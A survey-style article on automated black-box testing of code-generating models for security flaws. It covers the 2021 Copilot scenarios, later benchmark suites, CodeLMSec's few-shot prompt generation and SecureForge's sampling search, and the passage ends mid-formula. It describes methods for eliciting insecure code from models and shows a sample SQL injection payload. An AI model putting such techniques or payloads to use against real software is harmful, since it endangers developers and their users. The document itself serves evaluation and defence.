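# Systematic search for security vulnerabilities in black-box code generation models

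## Closed code models, software weaknesses and hand-written tests

Systematic search for security vulnerabilities in code generation models is a way of testing AI systems that write software. An automatic procedure composes many programming requests, sends them to a model, checks the returned code for security flaws, and keeps the requests that led to flawed code. These are ordinary requests, such as removing a subscriber from a database or saving an uploaded file, rather than requests for malware. Many models that developers use are closed, or "black-box", meaning that their owners sell access to the answers but keep the model itself private. Researchers began testing such models in 2021 with requests they wrote by hand, and from 2023 some used programs to write them.

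### What a tester of a closed model can see

A code generation model takes in text, called the prompt, and returns text. In *Security of Language Models for Code*, a survey of attacks on such models, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024) write the model as a function from an input space to an output space. In a code editor, the prompt may be the file a developer is working on, up to the cursor, and the output the next few lines. In a chat window, the prompt may be one sentence and the output a whole program.

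"Function" is slightly misleading, because the same prompt can give different code each time. The model produces its answer in small pieces called tokens. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software around it draws one at random using those probabilities. An early draw can determine whether a database query is safe, because the probabilities of later tokens depend on it. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is; at zero, the software always takes the most likely token. The results can vary widely. In *CWEval*, Peng, Cui and colleagues (2025) generated 100 programs for each test task with the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. On average, a single program had a 50% chance of both working and passing the security tests, and the chance that at least one of fifty programs would do so was 71%.

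Someone who holds a model's weights (the numbers set during training) can calculate how a change in the prompt affects the likelihood of an insecure line, but a tester of a closed model can only send prompts and read the output. Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021), in *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, met most of the practical problems this causes when they tested Copilot, the code completion tool that GitHub had released that June. GitHub did not disclose which lines of a file the tool uploaded or its default temperature. The team had to request suggestions by hand, under a rate limit. GitHub could also retrain the model at any time, which meant a rerun might test a different model, so the team archived every suggestion they received.

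Majdinasab, Bishop and colleagues (2023) confirmed that worry when they repeated part of the study in *Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot's Generated Code*. They could not determine which version of Copilot the original had used. The setting for the number of suggestions no longer worked, and Copilot returned a random number each time. It also no longer showed the confidence scores that the earlier team had recorded.

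Using date-stamped model versions, as Peng and colleagues did, avoids some of this trouble, but cost then becomes the constraint. Their 119 tasks, with 100 samples at each of four temperatures, come to 47,600 programs per model. They tested the larger models at only one temperature, citing a limited budget.

### Weaknesses and static analysis

To count insecure programs a tester needs a list of what counts as insecure. Nearly everyone in this field uses the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a numbered catalogue of types of software weakness that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. CWE-89, for example, is SQL injection. SQL is the language in which programs address databases, and the weakness arises when a program pastes a user's text straight into a command:

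```python
cursor.execute("DELETE FROM subscribers WHERE email = '" + email + "'")
```

A visitor who enters an email address loses one subscription. A visitor who enters `' OR '1'='1` turns the condition into one that is true of every row, and the program deletes the whole list. The usual repair hands the text over separately, so that the database never reads it as part of the command:

```python
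cursor.execute("DELETE FROM subscribers WHERE email = %s", (email,))
```

Both versions do the same job for an honest user, which is why an ordinary functional test will not tell them apart.

The catalogue is a tree, with broad entries above narrow ones, and one piece of code can fall under several entries. Pearce and colleagues give the example of a shopping-list program in C that asks how many items to expect and reserves that much memory without checking the answer. It counts as improper input validation (CWE-20), a more specific failure to check a quantity (CWE-1284), and excessive memory allocation (CWE-789). A claim that a model produces "thirty types of weakness" therefore depends partly on which level of the tree is counted.

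Most studies check generated code with static analysis, which examines code without running it. CodeQL, GitHub's analyser, builds a graph of the program and runs queries over it. A query for SQL injection looks for a route by which text from a user reaches a database command without being made safe. The Python query set that Pearce and colleagues demonstrate checks 153 properties. Semgrep, another widely used tool, matches code against written patterns. The alternative is dynamic analysis, which runs the program and attacks it. Static analysis needs no attack inputs and scales to thousands of programs, though it misses some flaws and raises some false alarms. It remains common. *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (2026), for example, relies on CodeQL.

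### Notation

Write F for the model and x for a prompt. An output y is one piece of code sampled from F(x). The detector D is whatever decides that code is vulnerable, whether a static analyser, a working exploit, another language model or a person; D(y) = 1 if it flags the output and 0 if it does not. The failure probability of a prompt is then

p(x) = Pr[ D(y) = 1 ], with y sampled from F(x).

Nobody can read p(x) off a closed model. A tester samples n outputs and takes the flagged share as an estimate:

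p̂(x) = ( D(y₁) + D(y₂) + … + D(yₙ) ) / n.

The estimate is rough when n is small. Six flagged outputs in 25 give an estimate of 24%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 43%, assuming the outputs are independent draws. Even a prompt with p(x) = 0.05 has a 72% chance of producing at least one flagged output in 25 tries, so an "eliciting prompt", meaning one that has led to vulnerable code at least once, may be one that the model nearly always answers safely. Because p(x) depends on D as well as on F, a new version of the analyser can change p(x) even if the model stays the same.

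A scenario suite runs every model on the same list of prompts x₁, …, xₘ, fixed in advance, and reports the share of outputs flagged. A search instead looks for many different prompts with high p(x), usually using the results so far to choose what to try next. The prompts need to differ in more than wording, since a hundred rewordings of one request would amount to one finding.

### The Copilot scenarios of 2021

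Pearce and colleagues built a test suite that many later ones copy or borrow from. For their main experiment, they started from MITRE's 2021 list of the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses and dropped seven, some because CodeQL could not detect them and others because they were architectural faults or categories too broad to represent with a specific example. They prepared three scenarios for each of the remaining 18, 54 in all. Each scenario is a short, unfinished program that has no flaw yet and stops where a naive continuation would introduce the weakness.

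According to the paper's tables, 28 of the 54 scenarios came from CodeQL's examples and documentation, nine from the examples in MITRE's CWE entries, and 17 from the authors. The team preferred the CodeQL examples because they were ready to be checked with CodeQL. This makes the test a little circular, because the maker of the detector also wrote the situations behind about half of it.

The team requested 25 suggestions for each scenario, inserted each one into the unfinished program, fixed minor errors such as a missing bracket, and discarded duplicates and any programs that still would not compile. They used CodeQL to check 40 of the scenarios and checked 14 manually. Their rules were conservative. They looked only for the weakness that the scenario targeted, so a login page that stored passwords insecurely could still pass a check for SQL injection. They also counted a program as safe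 if Copilot built a dangerous query but stopped before sending it to the database. They did not check whether the code did what the prompt asked.

Of the 1,084 valid programs, 477 (44%) were vulnerable. Copilot's top suggestion, the one a hurried developer is most likely to accept, was vulnerable in 24 of the 54 scenarios. C programs were vulnerable more often than Python programs (50% against 38%). Results also varied widely between scenarios. All 24 programs were vulnerable in one scenario about unchecked memory pointers, while none of the 18 programs were in one about redirecting web requests.

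A second experiment is more directly relevant to search. It tested 16 variants of the prompt for one SQL injection task. The original prompt gave six vulnerable programs out of 25. Replacing "remove" with "delete" in a comment gave nine, and adding the words "in a secure manner" gave ten. With 25 suggestions per prompt, chance could explain differences of that size. Changing the surrounding code, with the task and the weakness kept the same, made a difference that chance can hardly explain. None of 18 programs was vulnerable when a safely written database function appeared above the gap, compared with 17 of 18 when the function was unsafe.

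The paper also covers 18 scenarios in Verilog, a language for describing hardware, where 56 of 198 programs were vulnerable. This brings the total to 89 scenarios and 1,689 programs. The paper's discussion gives an overall vulnerability rate of 40.73%, but its own counts add up to 685 vulnerable programs, or 40.6%. Later papers usually quote the rate as "40%". The authors chose scenarios where a mistake was likely and call them artificial, so the rate does not estimate how much of the code that developers get from Copilot is insecure.

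### Copilot two years on

Majdinasab and colleagues reran the 29 Python scenarios, which cover 12 weaknesses, on a newer version of Copilot. Their abstract reports that the share of vulnerable programs fell from 36.54% to 27.25% (112 of 411), but their introduction gives 35.35% and 25.06%. The abstract's starting figure is also slightly below the original Python rate of 38.35%. For one scenario, their table lists one vulnerable program in 22, while the original table lists 11 in 21.

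The direction is probably right, but the size of the drop is hard to trust because the two teams removed duplicates by different methods and used different versions of CodeQL. They also judged password storage by different rules. Pearce and colleagues counted weak hashing (scrambling a password by a method that attackers can easily undo) as a flaw, and found 40 of 61 programs vulnerable. The replication ignored hash strength and found three of 46, so some of that drop may come from the change in rules.

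Some weaknesses became less common and others more common. In February 2023, GitHub had announced a filter against a few common patterns, including passwords written into the code, SQL injection and unsafe file paths. Passwords and keys written into the code disappeared from the results, though the authors attributed this partly to the change of CodeQL version. SQL injection fell from 33 of 57 programs to 23 of 52. Unsafe loading of YAML, a data format that can carry hidden commands, rose from 20 of 68 to 35 of 57.

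### The suites that followed

SecurityEval, which Siddiq and Santos published in 2022, widened the range of weaknesses but covers only Python. Each entry contains a prompt, usually the start of a function with a one-sentence description, and an insecure completion. According to *Toward Secure Code Generation* (2024), the entries come from CodeQL, the CWE catalogue, the rules of the code-checking company SonarSource, and earlier empirical work. The published set has 130 prompts for 75 CWEs, but *LLMSecCode* (2024) could obtain only 121 of them, for 69 CWEs.

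Tony, Mutas and colleagues (2023) derived the plain-English prompts in *LLMSecEval* from code. They took three working Copilot programs for each of the 54 scenarios from 2021 and had OpenAI's Codex model describe what each program did. Two of the authors then edited the descriptions by hand, deleting any mention of a vulnerability and any detail specific to one programming language. This left 150 of the 162 descriptions. The method reduced the amount of writing needed, but the prompts cover only the same 18 weaknesses and 54 scenarios as the 2021 suite.

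Meta's CyberSecEval went furthest towards automation. In *Purple Llama CYBERSECEVAL* (2023), Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues wrote 189 static rules and ran them over a large body of open-source code. For each hit, either the ten lines before the insecure line became a prompt for the model to continue, or a language model turned the insecure passage into an instruction. They then checked the answers with the same rules. Seven models from Meta's Llama 2 and Code Llama families and OpenAI's GPT family produced insecure code in 30% of cases on average. Newer models still write insecure code on these tests. *PurpCode* (2025), which checked the answers with a different analyser, reports 64.5% secure code for OpenAI's o4-mini and 67.9% for Anthropic's Sonnet 4.

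Mining real code produces many realistic tests, and Bhatt and colleagues could cover another weakness by adding a rule. But the same rules select the tests and judge the generated code, so the suite can neither test for nor detect a flaw that no rule describes. The prompts also come from public code, so the original passage may have been in a model's training data, a risk they acknowledge.

With CWEval, Peng and colleagues returned to writing tasks by hand so that they could judge generated code better. Each task has a precise description, a secure solution, at least one insecure solution that still works, and two sets of tests. One set checks that the code works, and the other runs it and checks for a bad outcome, such as an altered database or a read outside the permitted memory. The descriptions never hint at security, to imitate a user who is not thinking about it. The team used language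 models to translate tasks into other programming languages and checked the translations themselves. The suite is still in use, for instance in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026), which compares successive models.

| Suite | Origin of the prompts | Prompts | CWEs | Languages | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot scenarios (2021) | CodeQL and MITRE examples, authors | 89 | 18 software, 6 hardware | Python, C, Verilog | CodeQL, manual review |
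| SecurityEval (2022) | Four existing collections | 130 | 75 | Python | CodeQL, Bandit |
| LLMSecEval (2023) | Descriptions of Copilot's programs | 150 | 18 | Neutral wording | CodeQL |
| CyberSecEval (2023) | Mined from open-source code | 1,916 | 50 | Eight | Own static rules |
| CWEval (2025) | Written by hand | 119 | 31 | Five | Running the code |

### Why a fixed list is not enough

A fixed list of tasks lets researchers compare models on the same test and lets other teams repeat it, at least roughly. But hand-written tasks take a lot of work, and Peng and colleagues attribute CWEval's small size to a shortage of people. Expanding an existing list automatically only partly solves this problem. *Can You Really Trust Code Copilots?* (2025) generated a larger suite from 54 seed scenarios, but acknowledges that the diversity of those seeds still limits the suite.

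A deeper problem is that p(x) can change completely between two prompts that a test author would put in the same category. In the Copilot experiment, either none or almost all of the generated programs were vulnerable, depending on one neighbouring function. A test author who wrote only the version with the safe function would have recorded SQL injection as solved for that task. A fixed list covers only the contexts its authors thought of, and nobody can think of them all in advance. A search can try other contexts and use the model's outputs to identify which are dangerous.

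## Having the model write test prompts from vulnerable examples

In *CodeLMSec Benchmark*, Hajipour, Hassler and colleagues (2024) built what they present as the first automatic method for finding vulnerable code in a closed model's output. They showed a model a few pieces of vulnerable code and had it write opening lines for similar programs. They then gave those lines back to the same model as ordinary prompts and checked how it completed them. The team, based at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany, first posted the study in February 2023 and published it at an IEEE conference in March 2024.

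The generated openings are called "non-secure prompts", which is a little misleading because they are not meant to contain a flaw and many never lead to one.

### Why finding prompts means running the model backwards

The model F takes a prompt x and returns an output y. A tester looking for weaknesses knows what kind of y to look for, such as a database query with a user's text pasted into it, and wants an x that produces it. Finding x from y means inverting F, and the conference paper describes its method as an "approximate inversion" of the model.

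Since the model's answers are partly random, the inverse is a probability distribution over prompts. Let P(y | x) be the probability that the model answers prompt x with code y. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a particular piece of code came from a particular prompt:

P(x | y) = P(y | x) · P(x) / P(y)

Here P(x) is how common the prompt is and P(y) is how common the code is. If y is vulnerable, prompts drawn from P(x | y) would make very good tests, because developers could plausibly write them and they would tend to produce the flaw. But a tester of a closed model generally cannot calculate the terms on the right. Even with full access to the weights, inversion typically requires training a dedicated model, as Hajipour (2024) notes in *AI Code Generation Models*, a doctoral thesis that retells the study with additions.

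Few-shot prompting offers a shortcut. A few worked examples of a task go into the prompt, and the model continues the pattern with no change to its weights. Suppose the prompt contains several pairs, each with a piece of vulnerable code followed by the opening lines of the program it came from. If the prompt ends with one more piece of vulnerable code, the natural continuation is an opening that fits it. A model trained on a lot of code has learned which imports, function names and comments tend to come before which kinds of code, so it can make a reasonable guess.

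This is only an approximation to P(x | y), because the model predicts which opening usually goes with code like this, whoever wrote it, rather than which opening would make the model itself write such code. An opening can fit the vulnerable example perfectly and still get a safe completion. That does little harm, because the tester tries every generated prompt on the model and checks the result, so a bad prompt wastes only a few samples. The method works as long as enough of the prompts are good.

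### From a vulnerable example to a tested program

The whole procedure is short:

```text
for each weakness:
    collect four vulnerable examples
    cut each one into harmless opening lines and a vulnerable remainder
    repeat five times:
        shuffle the examples and build a few-shot input
        sample k prompts from the model
        for each prompt, sample k' outputs from the same model
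    join each prompt to its outputs
    remove duplicates and programs with syntax errors
    run CodeQL on what is left
```

The team collected the examples from the SecurityEval dataset, CodeQL's documentation, the programs that Pearce and colleagues published, and Juliet, a public collection of flawed programs from which the team took C examples. The examples are short, averaging about 90 tokens in Python and 150 in C. The team split each one by hand so that the opening contained no vulnerability. In one SQL injection example from CodeQL, the opening consists of two imports, the first line of a function called `show_user`, and a comment that it shows a user from the users table. The remainder opens a connection to the database and puts the username directly into the query.

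Earlier research had shown that the order of the examples in a few-shot input affects the answer, so shuffling the same four examples into five orders should give a wider range of prompts than sampling one order five times as often. Shuffling can also change the target, because the model has to write an opening for whichever example comes last.

In the main experiment, k and k' were both 5. Five inputs gave 25 prompts for each weakness, and five outputs for each prompt gave 125 programs. In a larger run, the team raised both numbers to 15, which gave 75 prompts and 5 × 15 × 15 = 1,125 programs per weakness and generally turned up more vulnerable code.

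Five outputs are too few to estimate p(x) precisely for any single prompt. If CodeQL flags one of the five, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 72%. Sampling a few outputs from each of many prompts is better suited to finding weaknesses than to measuring how dangerous each prompt is.

The conference paper covers 13 weaknesses, ten in Python and four in C, with path traversal tested in both. The thesis adds weak cryptography and incorrect file permissions, both in Python. Eleven of these 15 were on MITRE's 2022 list of the 25 most dangerous weaknesses. The team chose weaknesses that static analysis can detect and left out those that depend on how a program is developed or deployed. They rejected fuzzing, which runs a program on large numbers of random inputs to make it fail, because of the computation it needs and the manual work of tracing each failure to its cause.

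### A worked example with log injection

Log injection (CWE-117) is a simple weakness with which to illustrate the method. Many programs keep a log, a file that records one event per line, which administrators read when something goes wrong. If a program copies a visitor's text into the log unchanged, the visitor can include a line break and forge an entry, such as a successful login by somebody else. Removing line breaks from the text before logging it prevents this.

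The thesis prints a simplified few-shot input for this weakness. In outline, with most of the code replaced by descriptions, it looks like this:

```text
first:
    (ask the user for a number; if the text is not a number,
     write that text to the log)
second:
    (import the logging library; start a function;
     describe in a comment what the function does)

first:
    (take a value from a web request and write it to the log)
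second:
    (import a web library; start a function;
     describe in a comment what the function does)

first:
    name = request.args.get('name')
    app.logger.info('User name: ' + name)
second:
    import logging
```

The label `first:` marks the vulnerable remainder and `second:` marks the opening, so the two halves appear in the opposite order from the original program. In the real input, a row of hash signs separates the examples. The experiments used three complete pairs, while the printed version has two. The last example contains only the vulnerable code and one import line, supplied to point the model towards relevant libraries, and the model has to write the rest of the opening.

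A suitable continuation might be:

```python
import logging
from flask import Flask, request

app = Flask(__name__)

def greet_visitor():
    '''
    read the visitor's name from the web address
    and record the visit in the log
    '''
```

These lines contain nothing unsafe, and a developer could easily have typed them. In the next step, the model receives only this opening, without the labels or the vulnerable examples. It might complete the function by logging the name as it arrived, in which case CodeQL should flag the program, or it might clean the name first.

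### What the generated prompts ask for

The thesis prints two outputs that show how different the prompts can be. ChatGPT wrote and completed one prompt, which consists of an import line and three lines of comment. The comment describes a function that reads a web page template, replaces a placeholder with a name taken from the request, and returns the page. ChatGPT wrote the function as described, but its code inserts the name without checking it. This is a cross-site scripting vulnerability (CWE-79), because a visitor can supply program code in place of a name and the page will run it.

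The prompt is harmless in itself, but it describes the risky step quite literally. To answer safely, the model has to add a precaution the prompt doesn't mention. Real requests are often like this, since developers describe what they want a page to do and rarely mention escaping special characters. But the wording came from a model that had just seen several examples of the flaw, and the method doesn't check how often real developers phrase the task that way.

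The other prompt is in C and contains no request. It includes five standard libraries, defines a small data structure, and stops at the first line of the main function, which left both the task and the method to CodeGen, the model that completed it. CodeGen wrote a program that takes a size from the user and multiplies it by the size of one item to decide how much memory to reserve. The multiplication can overflow, especially on a 32-bit machine, leaving too little memory for the data.

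Hajipour acknowledges that the intention behind the generated prompts is not always well defined, so there is no clear way to test whether the resulting programs work, only whether they are secure. This affects the share of outputs that pass. *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that security-only tests count code as secure even when it avoids the flaw by leaving out the requested function. Peng and colleagues built CWEval partly to fix this, and found serious inaccuracy in earlier evaluations. But CWEval requires a precise task description and a set of tests for every prompt, and the CodeLMSec method generates neither.

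### Three versions of the few-shot input

The team compared three ways of showing the examples to the model. Write oᵢ for the harmless opening of example i, vᵢ for its vulnerable remainder, and ℓ for the import lines supplied at the end. Each version samples a new prompt x from the same model F with a different input:

- FS-Code (few-shot code): x is sampled from F(v₁, o₁, v₂, o₂, v₃, o₃, v₄, ℓ). The model sees both halves of three examples and the vulnerable half of a fourth, as in the log-injection input.
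- FS-Prompt (few-shot prompt): x is sampled from F(o₁, o₂, o₃, ℓ). The model sees only openings and writes another one like them.
- OS-Prompt (one-shot prompt): x is sampled from F(o₁, ℓ). The model sees a single opening.

Only FS-Code tries to work backwards from vulnerable code to a prompt. FS-Prompt and OS-Prompt vary prompts that people have already linked to a weakness. Comparing FS-Code with FS-Prompt therefore shows how much the vulnerable code contributes, and comparing FS-Prompt with OS-Prompt shows the effect of more examples.

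The main tests used two models: ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo-0301), which is closed, and CodeGen, an open model with 6 billion parameters. The team ran CodeGen on their own machines but used only its prompts and outputs. ChatGPT also needed instructions, since it answers requests as well as continuing text. For writing Python prompts, the team told it to act as a Python developer, define a function, and describe the task in detailed comments. For writing the programs, they told it only to complete the code.

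| Version | ChatGPT, Python | ChatGPT, C | CodeGen, Python | CodeGen, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FS-Code | 501 | 232 | 124 | 140 |
| FS-Prompt | 484 | 206 | 94 | 97 |
| OS-Prompt | 354 | 141 | 113 | 129 |

The figures are counts of vulnerable programs. Each Python figure is out of at most 1,250 outputs, 125 for each of ten weaknesses, and each C figure is out of at most 500. The actual totals are smaller because the team removed duplicates and programs with syntax errors. The C figure of 232 may be slightly wrong, since the thesis's breakdown by weakness adds up to 228.

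With FS-Code, roughly 40% of ChatGPT's Python outputs were vulnerable, compared with about 10% of CodeGen's. Hajipour suggests that ChatGPT wrote more complex programs, which leave more room for flaws, and that differences in training data may have contributed. The two rates are not directly comparable, because each model wrote its own test prompts, and a model that writes more relevant prompts is tested on harder ones. In another experiment, the team separated the effect of the prompts from that of the model by running each model on the other's prompts.

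### How much the vulnerable code contributes

FS-Code found the largest number of vulnerable programs for both models in both languages. Its lead over FS-Prompt for ChatGPT in Python was small, 501 to 484, and could easily be due to chance. The gap was wider for CodeGen, at 124 to 94 in Python and 140 to 97 in C.

So ChatGPT could write almost as many productive prompts from the harmless openings alone. This makes sense if the opening largely determines the risk. Imports, a function name and a comment about showing a user from a table are enough to set up a database query, which makes SQL injection possible. The result also fits the 2021 finding that a change in the surrounding code could turn Copilot's answers from safe to vulnerable. But it makes "inversion" a less fitting name for the method, because FS-Prompt gives the model no vulnerable code to invert. The abstract on the project page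 for *CodeLMSec Benchmark* calls the method "a novel few-shot prompting approach", and the thesis also uses this plainer description.

The vulnerable code seems to matter more for particular weaknesses. The thesis gives a breakdown for Python, with totals higher than those in the conference paper because it covers two more weaknesses:

| Weakness that CodeQL found | ChatGPT, FS-Code | ChatGPT, FS-Prompt | ChatGPT, OS-Prompt | CodeGen, FS-Code |
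|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improper input validation (CWE-20) | 6 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Path traversal (CWE-22) | 31 | 48 | 72 | 19 |
| Command injection (CWE-78) | 26 | 49 | 39 | 4 |
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | 118 | 117 | 76 | 25 |
| SQL injection (CWE-89) | 5 | 4 | 10 | 3 |
| Code injection (CWE-94) | 35 | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| Log injection (CWE-117) | 38 | 26 | 32 | 15 |
| Weak cryptography (CWE-327) | 88 | 70 | 62 | 45 |
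| Unsafe deserialization (CWE-502) | 72 | 55 | 21 | 4 |
| Open redirect (CWE-601) | 65 | 54 | 43 | 11 |
| XML external entities (CWE-611) | 44 | 23 | 17 | 12 |
| Wrong permissions (CWE-732) | 9 | 2 | 3 | 12 |
| Other weaknesses | 71 | 106 | 47 | 32 |
| Total | 608 | 564 | 427 | 186 |

The clearest case is code injection, in which a program executes a user's text as part of its own code. With FS-Code, 35 of ChatGPT's programs had this flaw, compared with eight for FS-Prompt. Integer overflow in C followed the same pattern, with 63 for FS-Code and 24 for FS-Prompt. In these cases, the opening lines may not reveal what the rest of the program does. A function that "calculates the result of an expression" could run the user's text directly or parse it safely, and the vulnerable half of the example shows the model which kind of task the tester wants.

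For path traversal, where a user's file name leads outside the permitted folder, the order was reversed. The search found 72 vulnerable programs with a single opening, 48 with three openings, and 31 with the full examples. FS-Prompt also did better than FS-Code on command injection. A tester with a limited budget could reasonably start with FS-Code, but using it alone would miss some prompts that lead to vulnerable code.

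### How often the search hit its target

Each few-shot input targets one weakness, but CodeQL checks the resulting programs for every weakness it has a query for, by default 29 types in Python and 35 in C. The thesis presents the results as a grid with a row for each targeted weakness and a column for each weakness CodeQL found. The diagonal shows where the two match.

For ChatGPT, the percentages on the diagonal are high, so prompts built from examples of a weakness tended to produce that weakness. The pattern is less distinct for CodeGen. The totals above also limit the success rate, because they count every program with a given weakness, whatever its prompt was targeting. With FS-Code, CodeQL found SQL injection in only five of ChatGPT's programs, so at most five of the up to 125 programs generated from prompts targeting SQL injection contained it. CodeGen produced no code injection, so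 every attempt to produce that weakness failed.

Either the model handled these tasks safely or its prompts failed to create the dangerous situation, and the count doesn't show which. This limits the search's value as evidence of safety. Copilot had produced plenty of SQL injection on the hand-written scenarios, so five finds from ChatGPT might reflect safer database code, weak prompts, or programs in which CodeQL could not trace where the user's text came from.

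With FS-Code, 71 of the 608 vulnerabilities found in ChatGPT's code were of types outside the thesis's list, so examples of one flaw sometimes exposed another, untargeted one. Hajipour's team manually checked 140 randomly chosen programs that CodeQL had flagged and agreed with both the flag and the type of weakness in 135. This gives some assurance that the vulnerabilities are real, but the check did not cover vulnerable programs that CodeQL had passed as safe.

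### Number of examples and temperature

The team used four examples for each weakness in the FS-Code and FS-Prompt runs. Earlier research had put the best number of examples for few-shot prompting between two and ten, and suitable vulnerable code was hard to find.

Going from one opening (OS-Prompt) to several (FS-Prompt) raised ChatGPT's count from 354 to 484 in Python and from 141 to 206 in C, but lowered CodeGen's from 113 to 94 in Python and from 129 to 97 in C. A plausible explanation is that CodeGen, a smaller model that had not been trained to follow instructions, was worse at identifying what several openings had in common. But CodeGen's difference in Python is small, and it almost disappears with the thesis's larger set of weaknesses, where the counts are 145 for OS-Prompt and 141 for FS-Prompt.

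Temperature affects the method both when the model writes the prompts and when it completes them. At zero, each of the five few-shot inputs would always give the same prompt, and each prompt would always give the same program, so the 125 samples for a weakness would contain at most five different programs. At a very high temperature, the model begins to produce unlikely words, and the prompts can drift away from the weakness or stop making sense.

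The team used a temperature of 0.6 for both writing prompts and generating code, following earlier work on code generation. They also used nucleus sampling, which restricts each choice to the most probable tokens. When they later built a fixed set of 280 prompts for comparing models, they raised the temperature to 1.0 for writing the prompts, to make them more diverse, and lowered it to 0.2 for generating the code. Less variation in the code makes a comparison between models easier to repeat.

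### Asking for secure code, and testing Copilot

Hajipour and colleagues tested whether asking ChatGPT for secure code would help. They found 114 vulnerable outputs without the request and 110 with it, which is far too small a difference to count as an improvement. In the 2021 Copilot experiment, adding the words "in a secure manner" also did not reduce the number of vulnerable suggestions. Such a general request does not specify which vulnerability to avoid, and the ChatGPT test does not show whether a specific instruction, such as one to remove line breaks before logging, would have worked better.

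The team also applied their approach to GitHub Copilot. They used 109 prompts to generate 783 outputs, of which 243 (31%) were vulnerable. This rate is lower than the 44% in the main 2021 experiment, but both the prompts and the version of Copilot had changed, so the difference does not show that Copilot improved. The experiment does show that generated prompts can expose weaknesses in a commercial coding assistant as well as in a model that researchers query directly.

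These results all come from 2023 models. Newer models may write safer code, but they may also write better test prompts, so the number of vulnerabilities found could rise or fall. Most evidence on newer models comes from fixed lists of prompts and does not settle this. For example, *Broken by Default* (2026) tested seven models in production use in early 2026 on 500 prompts for ordinary programming tasks. It divided the prompts equally among five groups of weaknesses in advance and queried every model at temperature zero. This makes the test easy to repeat but leaves out the step in which a model writes the prompts.

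### Dependence on the seeds

The search starts from examples of vulnerable code, or seeds. The choice of seeds shapes the rest of the search because the model imitates their libraries, their style and the kinds of mistakes they contain. Hajipour et al. acknowledge as a limitation that choosing the examples by hand could bias the results, but say they reduced the bias by drawing several examples of each weakness from different sources.

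This helps, but the sources are not fully independent. SecurityEval and the 2021 Copilot scenarios both drew on CodeQL's examples, which CodeLMSec also used directly. Much of the seed material, especially for Python, therefore comes from the organisation that wrote the rules for judging the output, as in the 2021 study. The search would probably miss a form of weakness that is absent from both the seeds and the rules.

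Seeds can also contain mistakes. The notes to s2e-lab's *SecurityEval*, the public copy of the dataset kept by its creators, record that a later version corrected typing errors and removed a prompt that deliberately asked for vulnerable code. Using that prompt as a seed would undermine a search for vulnerabilities that arise from ordinary requests. Because the method needs only four examples per weakness, someone can read each one carefully.

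A tester can also extend the method to another weakness with about four short examples and a detector for it, without writing a whole set of scenarios. Realistic examples are hard to get, however. Hajipour considered using CVEs, entries in the public register of vulnerabilities discovered in actual products, but judged this impractical because someone would have to extract the relevant code from each product and turn it into a small standalone program. The search therefore starts from textbook cases. It can vary their setting and wording, but a new prompt can have at most 25 tokens and the code at most 150, which keeps the programs to one or a few functions. As a result, the search largely cannot find flaws that arise from the way several files work together.

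The method also does not use its findings to guide the search, because CodeQL runs only after the model has written all the prompts and programs. If all five outputs for one prompt are vulnerable, the search does not explore similar prompts, and if a whole group of prompts produces only safe code, the search keeps drawing from the same few-shot inputs. Increasing k and k' gives the tester more attempts, but earlier results still do not affect later prompts.

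## Moving from one failing prompt to the next

A search can also test one prompt, measure how often the answers are vulnerable, and use the result to choose what to try next. SecureForge, which Houjun Liu, Lisa Einstein, John Jang and colleagues at Stanford University released in May 2026, first finds a few hundred ordinary requests that lead to vulnerable code. It then rewrites each one repeatedly, and continues from a rewrite or drops it according to how often the detector flags the code that the model returns.

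SecureForge works on closed models. One trusted model writes the requests, the rewrites and the functional tests, and the model under test writes the code. The Stanford team used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as the trusted model, according to *Custom Prompts for Safer Code*, an article from the online education company DeepLearning.AI. Using the same capable model to test every other model avoids a problem with CodeLMSec, in which weak models write themselves easy tests, although GPT-5.4 was also one of the models under test.

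### Writing the first requests

The first stage starts from MITRE's list of the 25 most dangerous weaknesses. For each one, the trusted model reads the CWE description and writes a realistic programming task in which the weakness could arise. According to the documentation for *SecureForge*, the Stanford Intelligent Systems Laboratory's public version of the software, the model also receives prompts from the 2021 Copilot study as examples. Those hand-written scenarios therefore still influence this search.

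A task written from a description of SQL injection may mention SQL injection or ask for it, so the trusted model removes any reference to a vulnerability and leaves only the programming task. For example, a request for a function that looks up a user by name in a database would pass, but not one for a function "vulnerable to SQL injection". Another step makes the task more specific by naming a suitable library. This probably also helps the detector, since many static rules describe unsafe calls in particular libraries.

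The team also told the model under test that it was writing production code and should, for example, turn off debugging traces. Without this reminder, a model might reasonably write a demonstration with debugging left on, and Semgrep would report this as a flaw even though a developer might have wanted it.

Semgrep then checks several programs for each request, and SecureForge keeps the requests that led to vulnerable code. The team collected 20 for each weakness, or 500 in all. They used half as seeds for the second stage and the other half for evaluation. In that evaluation, models told to write secure code still produced vulnerable programs 23% of the time.

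Each request also comes with tests that check whether the program does its job, which CodeLMSec could not provide. The team can therefore distinguish working programs that have a security flaw from programs that would never have run. The trusted model also writes these tests, so a working program could fail because a test is wrong.

Requests with mentions of vulnerabilities removed led to vulnerable code more often than scenarios taken directly from the CWE descriptions. The team suggests that safety training has made models careful when a request sounds malicious but has done little to prevent accidental flaws. Naming a library could explain part of the difference.

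### A random walk over prompts

The second stage uses the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, which samples from a probability distribution by comparing the relative probabilities of two candidates at a time. This suits prompts because the algorithm doesn't require a full list of candidates, and nobody can list every request a developer might make.

Write u(x) for the chance that a user would write prompt x. SecureForge aims to sample prompts from the target distribution

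π(x) ∝ p(x) · u(x),

where ∝ means "proportional to". A prompt gets a high weight if it fails often and developers are likely to write it. One that fails 90% of the time but accounts for one request in a million gets less weight than one that fails 10% of the time and accounts for one in a thousand. By Bayes' rule, π(x) is also the chance that x was the request behind a vulnerable output picked at random from everything users receive. A true sample from π would therefore show which requests cause the most trouble in practice.

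From the current prompt x, the trusted model proposes a rewrite x′. Let g(x′ | x) be the chance that it turns x into x′. The general rule accepts the rewrite with probability

α = min( 1, [ p(x′) · u(x′) · g(x | x′) ] / [ p(x) · u(x) · g(x′ | x) ] ).

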